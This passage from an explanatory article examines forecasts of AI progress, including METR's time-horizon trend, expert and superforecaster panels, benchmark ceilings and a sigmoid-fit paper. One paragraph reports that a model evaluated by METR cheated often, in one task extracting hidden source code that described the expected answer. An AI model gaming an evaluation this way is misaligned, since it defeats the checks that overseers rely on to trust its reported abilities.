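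GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a horizon of about five minutes. A trend line that starts in 2024 therefore begins on the easy stretch, and its 89-day doubling time may be too short for later growth. However, growth stayed fast after 30 minutes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, both past the easy stretch, the horizon doubled about every 113 days. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

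### Forecasters who departed from the line

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasons to expect much faster progress in 2025 than occurred. GPT-5, OpenAI's main release that summer, had a time horizon of 2.3 hours on the test METR was then using, only somewhat above the 1.6 hours given by a trend line that starts at Claude 3.7 Sonnet and doubles every 207 days. For 2026 he expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post from November 2026. By then METR had investigated Anthropic and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). If that estimate holds up, Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 was too cautious.

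Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Biological Anchors and now works at METR, published her forecast for 2026 on 14 January. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend gave somewhat under 20 hours by December. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case the faster recent pace was real. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40.

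Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later. If its horizon was 12 hours, even the old 207-day doubling time would lead to 36 hours by the end of the year, close to the top of Cotra's range. In early March she wrote that her forecast already looked much too low, and she now guessed more than 100 hours. Reaching 100 hours from 12 in February requires a doubling about every 107 days. She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. She was more impressed that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and that AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months.

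Some people used METR's trend line to argue that AI would progress more slowly. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, published soon after the paper, called the results evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of human-level AI. That was a fair reading if the line kept its slope, which would put the time horizon at one working month in 2029.

*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 forum post, was more hostile to the chart. Its author thought the line had too few points, and that even if it continued, a one-month horizon around 2030 would fall short of human-level AI, since important new ideas can take as long as a doctoral thesis. The author also argued that the line combined two kinds of model, because ordinary language models seemed to have levelled off at a few minutes and only reasoning models had continued the trend. A reader replied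 that two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were not reasoning models, had reached 18 and 28 minutes, compared with 9 for GPT-4o.

The author later added a note at the top that reads "EDIT 2026: It looks like I was wrong!" But the complaint about too few data points has held up well, because the doubling time still depends heavily on which models are included. In the replies, forecasters who expected faster progress were already allowing for a doubling time of about four months. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at that rate gives a time horizon of 7 hours for February 2026, which is closer to the measurement than the 3.2 hours given by the 207-day trend line.

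### When the test runs out of hard tasks

To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually solves. Suppose a test's hardest items are 20 tasks of 12 hours each, and β is again 0.6. (This example is invented, and it uses only those 20 tasks.)

| 12-hour tasks solved | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 12 hours |
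| 12 of 20 | 19 hours |
| 14 of 20 | 32 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 60 hours |
| 18 of 20 | 152 hours |

Two more successes raise the estimated horizon by 7 hours at the top of the table and by 92 hours at the bottom. No tasks are longer than 12 hours, so any horizon above that is an extrapolation along the fitted curve. If the model solves all 20 tasks, the curve sets no upper limit on the horizon.

METR's test had reached this stage by early 2026. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The January revision raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which lowered the top of the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. For the next model, the top was again more than five times the estimate. Lee notes that Opus 4.6's 12 hours was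 double the figure for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, and that nobody could tell whether this was a real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain as well. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Errors in those estimates mostly affect the newest models' horizons, so they change the trend's slope. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimates, Opus 4.6's horizon could be nearer 6 hours than 12, while GPT-4's would stay the same. The doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 would then be 134 days instead of 97.

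Better timings would take much more skilled work. Four attempts at each of twenty 100-hour tasks would take 8,000 hours, more than three times the total for all the timing in the 2025 paper. Many attempts would fail, and METR discards the times of failed attempts. In that paper, only 286 of the 558 attempts on the two harder groups of tasks succeeded.

On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. An August copy of the page showed no later model and listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time-horizon estimate. The existing test therefore could not reliably score forecasts of 24 or 100 hours by the end of the year.

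Cotra also doubts that the measure means much at that length. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project usually divides well, and a project of several years nearly always does. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, an AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing them among copies of itself. Its horizon would then jump far above any exponential trend. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

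### Horizons inferred from other benchmarks

A model's horizon can also be estimated from its scores on other tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Epoch AI uses the same approach, in different units, for the ECI. Ho, Denain and colleagues compared their scale with METR's horizons and found that a capability score *C* corresponds to a horizon of about e^(3.69*C* − 4.58) minutes. GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives a horizon of about three hours.

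The best score had been rising by about 0.55 a year. Under the formula, that multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months. (The paper's main text gives five months, but its calculation yields four.) Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

These appear to be weeks of 168 hours, day and night. The yearly rise in the score has an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Adding three years at either rate to GPT-5's score and applying the formula gives 440 and 5,000 hours, which are 2.6 and 30 such weeks. A 168-hour week is almost the same as METR's 167-hour working month, so the forecast amounts to about 17 months of one person's full-time work. (The central figure is harder to reproduce, since the score of 4.4 that the paper projects for 2028 gives 11 weeks.)

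The calculation also shows that the interval covers only uncertainty about the growth rate. It leaves out any change in the trend and errors in the formula, which explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. Ho and colleagues call their projection naive and note that it ignores what drives the trend. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with METR's doubling times gives very different horizons for the same month: half a working month at 207 days, six working months at 131 days, and 14 working years at 89 days. Only the six-month horizon falls inside the interval.

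*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 post, gives a rougher rule: in METR's sample, five points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days. This doesn't independently confirm METR's 131 days, because the rule comes from METR's own horizons. The post also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That is above Cotra's January median and well below her March guess. Todd based his estimate on Anthropic's version of the index, and it assumes that the relationship between index and horizon still holds at lengths where METR could not check it.

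### The November 2026 update

METR published a broader set of evaluations on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, examine public models' abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, and their full title adds that these are getting harder to measure. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than any in the original test, and others that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. It reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. (It also gives the doubling time of the original chart as four months, which is the recent pace; the 2025 paper found seven.)

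Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America links this difference to reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR has no series going back to 2019 for that kind of task, so a forecaster who applies the doubling time from coding tasks to it assumes that performance on both improves at the same rate.

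## Expert panels against trend lines

A panel's median forecast removes some of the error peculiar to individual forecasters. Since 2021, several panels have forecast AI progress on questions with a fixed date and a clear answer. Their organisers seldom scored a trend line on the same questions, but readers can often construct one from the published numbers.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains competition problems for high school students, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other two test video recognition and image classifiers' accuracy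 on pictures altered to fool them.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. They had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025. But progress on altered images was slower than they expected.

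The prizes, about $20 per question for the average participant, might have been too small to encourage careful forecasts. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50% even then. Steinhardt suspected that most machine learning researchers would have done worse than the contest's forecasters. Nobody can check this, since *Language models surprised us* reports finding no similar advance predictions from other researchers.

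A trend line would not have made the MATH forecast accurate, because the benchmark was new and had almost no history. Its best score was 6.9%. The forecasts came due on 30 June 2022, the same day Google's language model Minerva raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%. If Google had published a day later, the no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right and the contest's forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

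### Trend lines for June 2023

In July 2022, Steinhardt (2022) calculated trend lines in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* before settling on his own forecasts for June 2023. He estimated that scores on MATH had been rising by 2.9 points a month, a pace that would take them to 85.1%. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after huge early gains, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their former pace, which gives 71%.

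For MMLU he estimated gains of 1.2 points a month and a milder slowdown, to 75% of that pace. He started from 74.2%, the score he calculated for a model combining the strengths of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which held the record of 67.5%, and Minerva, which was much better on science and mathematics questions. From there the trend gives 89% at full pace and 85% at the slower one.

| Forecast made in summer 2022 | MATH | MMLU |
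|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Trend at full pace | 85% | 89% |
| Trend at reduced pace | 71% | 85% |
| Hypermind median | 64% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The results come from Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023). He rates the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, slightly above himself. The crowd's median forecast for MATH was 74%, and its MMLU forecast was close to his.

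All the human forecasts beat the no-change forecast. The full-pace trend missed MATH by 15 points but came within three on MMLU, where Hypermind missed by 14. The reduced-pace trend came within two points on both. It resembles a damped trend, but Steinhardt chose the damping by eye after looking at other benchmarks, so its accuracy is partly due to his judgement. He then combined this trend with other considerations, and his resulting forecasts were slightly further from both results. With only two questions, that difference may be luck.

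His list of causes for MATH was partly right. He thought the largest gain might come from a better way of choosing among a model's many attempts at a problem. Researchers did find one, worth about 10 points, but they had trained it on data that the contest rules excluded. By his own rough accounting, most of the gain that did count came from a bigger, better-trained model and from training on solutions written out step by step. He had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. His forecast of the total was still about right.

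### Scores that stop at 100%

If scores on the MATH benchmark had kept rising by 2.9 percentage points a month, they would have reached 120% in June 2024. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so a linear trend must eventually fail, even if it fits past scores well.

The usual repair is the *logit transform*. If *p* is the share of correct answers, its logit is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer against a wrong one. The logit has no upper or lower limit. A forecaster converts past scores to logits, extends a straight line through them, and converts each point *x* on the line back to a score with *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). A steady rise in the logit multiplies the odds by the same factor each year. In an invented case, a system starts at 50% and its odds double every year:

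| Year | Odds | Score | Straight line through the first two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 100% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% | 117% |

On MATH, the score rose from 6.9% in March 2021 (a logit of −2.60) to 50.3% in June 2022 (a logit of 0.01). That is a rise of 2.61 in just under 16 months, or 1.98 a year. Another year at that rate gives a score of 88%, and a second year gives 98%. The logit transform avoids the straight line's impossible 120%, but its forecast for June 2023 is further from the actual result of 69.6% than the straight line's 85%. Changing the scale can't correct the slope, which both lines take from the one jump on the day Google published Minerva's score.

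For MMLU, a straight line on the logit scale from GPT-3's 43.9% in July 2020 to Chinchilla's 67.5% in March 2022 gives a forecast of 81% for June 2023, about five points too low. Part of the error arises because the standard logit assumes a floor of 0%, while guessing on MMLU's four-option questions scores 25%. Using ln((*p* − 0.25)/(1 − *p*)) instead raises the forecast to 84%. The ceiling may also need adjusting, because errors in a benchmark's answer key can put the highest achievable score below 100%.

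Logits also exaggerate small differences near the ends of the scale. A rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%, though a couple of mislabelled questions on a short test could produce the smaller rise. A benchmark with scores that high has little left to measure, and Ho and colleagues observe that most AI benchmarks reach this point within years or even months. On their combined scale, a model that has nearly solved an old test can still show progress on a newer one.

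### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Its 169 participants were either experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, or *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores them on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

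Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four AI outcomes, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%. Three of the outcomes were scores on MATH, MMLU and a reading test called QuALITY. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

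Some superforecasters seem to have missed the news about Minerva. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, their 95th percentile in the tournament's first round for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. That is less than five points above the score Google had just published for Minerva.

Participants made the opposite error on climate technology, where they overestimated progress. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. A general reluctance to expect technical progress therefore can't explain the errors on AI.

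The Institute also scored two simple baselines, a no-change forecast and a forecast that continued the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either one. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the group beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat the trend forecast.

These scores pool all 38 questions, though. Many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that hardly change, and the Forecasting Research Institute gives this as part of the reason the simple rules did so well. AI benchmark scores were changing fast, so a no-change forecast could win the pooled comparison and still do badly on every AI question. The pooled result also doesn't show how the trend rule did on AI alone.

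### Three hours by the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, which it surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked all three groups to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The longest measured so far was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

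A trend forecast is easy to construct because a time horizon has no ceiling, so constant percentage growth can be extrapolated without a logit transformation. There are 255 days from 20 April to 31 December. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon doubles 1.2 times and reaches 3.4 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the recent pace, it doubles 2.1 times and reaches 6.4 hours. The expert median was also 3.4 hours, so it adds nothing to the slower trend forecast, though the experts may not have used METR's line at all.

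On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The seven-month line would have reached that figure at the end of November and the four-month line in late August.

| Starting point | End of 2026, seven-month doubling | End of 2026, four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on 20 April | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 1.5 hours two months earlier | 4.2 hours | 9.1 hours |
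| 3.1 hours on 8 May | 6.7 hours | 12 hours |

The middle row assumes a record that is two months old, because records are usually some weeks old when someone forecasts from them. The two-month figure is invented, but it changes the result considerably, so the trend forecast is less definite than "3.4 hours" makes it look.

METR had added no newer model to its chart by August, so the latest 80% horizon was still 3 hours 6 minutes. A model with a horizon only 10% longer would pass the expert median. In principle, METR can measure the 80% horizon more easily than the 50% horizon, because its test includes tasks of three to eight hours. But METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that it has too few tasks that the newest models fail, and this shortage affects 80% estimates too.

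The panel's longer-range forecast departs much further from the trend. The median expert gave even odds that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters' median was 2028. To go from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours during 2030, the horizon would have to double about every two and a half to three years. At seven months per doubling, it would grow from 1.5 to eight hours by September 2027.

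Perhaps the experts expect progress to slow abruptly after this year. They may also have answered the two questions without comparing them, and "eight hours of expert work" may sound harder than another point on a chart. The medians come from separate questions, so together they may not describe any one person's view.

### Whether experts are too slow

After an earlier round of the panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The record so far mostly supports this, but it contains less independent evidence than it seems to. The two big misses in the 2021 contest were on MATH and MMLU, and the same benchmarks made up half of the AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament. Much the same wave of language models produced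 the surprise each time.

The choice of questions can also make a panel look too cautious. Organisers like benchmarks that current systems fail but might soon pass, and developers then work on those benchmarks. A panel could judge AI progress correctly on average and still underestimate it on a list of tests that were all close to being solved. A fairer list would include measures, chosen in advance, that turned out to barely move.

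Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts from 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. In the table, the starting values for the first, second and last benchmarks include results for OpenAI's o3, which became public while the survey was open.

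| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
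| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.63% |

The no-change forecast beats the median only in the last row. The forecasters were too optimistic on SWE-bench Verified. Their forecast of 88% exceeded the 87% of problems that any model had ever solved in Epoch AI's own runs. Their forecast was much too low on Cybench and missed by even more on revenue.

A trend line would have missed the revenue figure too. The starting value was months old, and the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion from the corrected starting value, but it grew 4.8-fold.

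The FrontierMath forecast looks like the most accurate of all, partly because some respondents had already seen o3's result. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that before o3, the best score was 2% and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 reached before the end of 2024. People who answered after the o3 result gave much higher forecasts.

The AI Digest recruited these respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts came close on most benchmarks, but the group had unusually high expectations of AI, so the survey doesn't show that experts in general have stopped underestimating it. Within the group, however, those who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

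Some community forecasts of general AI, including medians on Metaculus, moved later during 2025 and 2026 even as benchmark scores rose. The two trends can be consistent, because a forecaster can expect high scores and still doubt that they mean much for real work. Epoch AI describes this doubt as a crucial difference between Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades, and the forecaster Eli Lifland, whose median was about 2031.

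### When AI would match the best forecasters

ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems forecast, has produced a rare direct comparison between a trend line and people. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) describes the benchmark's initial 1,000 questions about future events, along with forecasts from language models, superforecasters and the public. At that time, the best models did only about as well as the public's median forecast.

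*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) extended a straight line through the models' scores and found that it reached the superforecasters' level in late 2026. It compared this with two predictions from a recent podcast, in which Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two.

The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The trend line had put parity a few months too late, Cowen's forecast was about right, and Silver's was far off. Forecasting accuracy scores have a limit, as test scores do, so nobody could extend this line indefinitely either, but the limit made little difference over a single year.

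The superforecasters had also forecast when AI would beat them, in a survey the Institute published in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) says the survey's summary and full report left different impressions, and it rejects the word "bullish" for the superforecasters' answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in how people read the survey.

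## A forecast that growth would flatten

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania forecast a slowdown and proposed a cause for it. In February 2026, they fitted a *sigmoid* to METR's time horizons. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Their curve had already passed its steepest point.

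### A turning point in June 2025

Ge and colleagues used 15 models that were among the best available when they came out, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their curve is

horizon = γ × σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *d* is the release date, γ is the ceiling, δ₁ sets how steeply the curve rises, and δ₂ moves it earlier or later. The horizon gains more minutes each month until it reaches half the ceiling, and fewer after that. The fit puts this turning point at 6 June 2025, whereas METR's researchers had reported one far in the future. Of the 15 models, Grok 4 was released closest to that date, on 9 July 2025, and METR measured its horizon at a little under two hours. The curve therefore levels off at no more than about four hours.

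### Base ability times reasoning ability

A fitted curve doesn't explain why growth should slow, so Ge and colleagues also built a small structural model with two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × *b* × (1 + γ₂ × *r*).

The base ability *b* comes from the main stage of training and ordinary fine-tuning. The reasoning ability *r* comes from the extra training behind reasoning models and is zero for other models. Each follows its own sigmoid over time. The two multiply because reasoning depends on a capable base model and makes that model much more useful.

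The fit puts the turning point for base ability at 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview. The turning point for reasoning is 6 June 2026, by coincidence exactly a year after the simple fit's. On this account, improvement in base models slowed because making them larger became too expensive, and reasoning kept overall ability growing. The fitted model's forecasts stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten.

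A theorem in the paper shows how a series of such technologies can look like exponential growth. It simplifies the model to a product of *k* sigmoids with evenly spaced turning points:

*f*(*x*) = σ(*x* − α) × σ(*x* − 2α) × … × σ(*x* − *k*α), with α at least 2.

1. Long before its turning point, each factor grows almost exactly like e^*x*. All *k* of them multiplied together grow like e^(*kx*).
2. A factor that has passed its turning point is close to 1 and adds little further growth. The product keeps growing, but with fewer factors behind it.
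3. After the last turning point the product lies between 1/4 and 1, its ceiling, and growth is nearly over.

The product's growth rate at any moment is the sum of 1 − σ(*x* − *i*α) over all the factors. With three technologies and turning points at 4, 8 and 12, the rate is about 3 at the start, 2 at *x* = 6, 1 at *x* = 10 and 0.1 at *x* = 14. A short stretch of this curve would be hard to distinguish from an exponential, so a good exponential fit doesn't prove that a plateau is far away.

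However, every term in that sum can only fall, so the simplified model's percentage growth rate never rises, whereas METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. The full two-part model can reproduce a speed-up because its formula includes a "1 +" that the theorem leaves out. While *r* is tiny, reasoning contributes almost nothing to growth, but its contribution rises with *r*.

The plateau is also an assumption, because a product of a fixed number of technologies, each with a ceiling, must itself have a ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the plateau and that the real question is whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will arrive. They leave that question to experts in the field.

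### What the fit table compares

The paper scores each curve by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the curve and METR's measured horizons. The horizons appear to be in minutes, so errors of 27 and 340 correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | What the fit tried to match |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | 27 | Horizons in minutes |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 204 | Success and failure on tasks |
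| METR's exponential | 340 | Logarithms of the horizons |
| Two-part model with splines (flexible joined curves) | 512 | Success and failure on tasks |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | Success and failure on tasks |

The sigmoid's advantage over METR's exponential is weak evidence. All the scores are in-sample, so they measure how well each curve fits the same data that determined its shape. The sigmoid has three adjustable parameters and the exponential has two, which makes it easier for the sigmoid to fit closely. The sigmoid is also the only curve in the table that the researchers fitted by minimising the error in the middle column.

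The table shows the effect of that last difference. If γ₂ is close to zero, the two-part exponential model becomes a plain exponential, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. Its error is eight times as large because the fitting procedure had a different objective. Similarly, the two-part sigmoid model could have matched the plain sigmoid but has more than seven times its error.

Scoring in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A 10% miss on GPT-5's 138 minutes is 13.8 minutes, or 190 when squared. A tenfold miss on GPT-2, forecasting 20 seconds instead of 2, is 0.3 minutes, or 0.09 when squared, so it counts about 2,000 times less. METR's exponential has a total squared error of about 5,100 over the 15 models, and a 71-minute miss on one recent model would produce about that much.

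Ge and colleagues concede most of this. They call the comparison unfair and in-sample scoring a key limitation, and they present their work as a competing hypothesis, not a rigorous forecast. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible. The version for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has a firmer title, "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". In its abstract, they repeat that they do not aim to establish a rigorous forecast, and they call for stricter ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

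Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) makes a stricter comparison by fitting several curves to four measures of AI capability and checking how well each curve predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. The results are consistent with Ge and colleagues' view that reasoning is important, but show no sign of the flattening they suggested.

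### What later models scored

METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on 19 December 2025, with a horizon of about 4.8 hours on the original test. This was above the plain sigmoid's ceiling, which cast doubt on the curve, but the 95% interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty, too wide for this measurement alone to settle the matter. The paper, dated 9 February, does not include Claude Opus 4.5.

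Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR measured this on its revised test, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion brings it to only about six hours. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Even its 80% horizon, just over three hours, is not far below the sigmoid's ceiling for the 50% horizon.

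Later measurements are less clear. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended so heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating that a forecaster can't use it to choose between two curves. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The only figures for November are second-hand. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's task set had changed again by then, but a 40-hour week is ten times the sigmoid's original ceiling. METR's 207-day exponential trend was also too low, though by less. It gives 6.4 hours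 for early September 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra, which is about a sixth of a 40-hour week.

The two-part model did better than the plain sigmoid. Its forecasts matched METR's exponential until July 2026, so during the spring both were too low by about the same amount. Only AI models released after July can show which of the two forecasts is more accurate, and the November figures are evidence against a plateau.

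### Early data and the ceiling

Ge and colleagues might have got a very different ceiling from slightly different data. In an invented example, a quantity starts at 1 and reaches 16 four years later. The table shows three sigmoids and an exponential that pass through both points.

| Ceiling | Turning point | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | year 4.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 16 | 31 | 40 |
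| 100 | year 6.3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 16 | 45 | 94 |
| 1,000 | year 9.9 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16 | 62 | 516 |
| None (exponential) | never | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |

For the first four years, no curve is more than 16% above the exponential, and the uncertainty in most of METR's horizon estimates is much larger than that. By year 10, the highest forecast is 26 times the lowest. If the year 2 measurement happened to be 4.6 instead of 4.0, the best-fitting ceiling could fall from infinity to 40.

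*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this happens. The standard sigmoid grows at a rate of *k*(1 − *y*/*L*), where *y* is its current level and *L* its ceiling. While *y* is small, the bracket is close to 1, so we can estimate *k* from the data but learn hardly anything about *L*. After the turning point the reverse is true. Some sigmoids are purely exponential up to half the ceiling, so even perfect measurements from the early part would be the same for every ceiling.

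A forecaster who fits a sigmoid anyway tends to get a turning point close to the present and a ceiling around twice the current level. The 2026 fit was similar, with a turning point five months before the last model in its data. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the turning point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth will slow abruptly.

They found the same error in other fields. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but production kept rising. A July 2020 study used a sigmoid and machine learning to forecast that COVID-19 infections would total 14 million worldwide. By September 2021, the count was at least ten times the forecast.

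Knowing the underlying process helps more than using a better curve-fitting method. In a simulation, Sandberg and colleagues drew five noisy points from the early part of a sigmoid with a true ceiling of 1. Over 500 repetitions, their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, and 1.04 when they already knew the growth rate. This improvement is less impressive than it looks because they initially treated every ceiling from 0 to 2 as equally likely, so an estimate that ignored the data would have been exactly 1.

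### Solar panels, birth rates and the Lindy rule

Scott Alexander, who reviewed Biological Anchors, discusses the February paper in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but complains that people who cite this often assume the flattening starts when they happen to be looking. He ranks three forecasts that made this mistake and puts the AI paper first.

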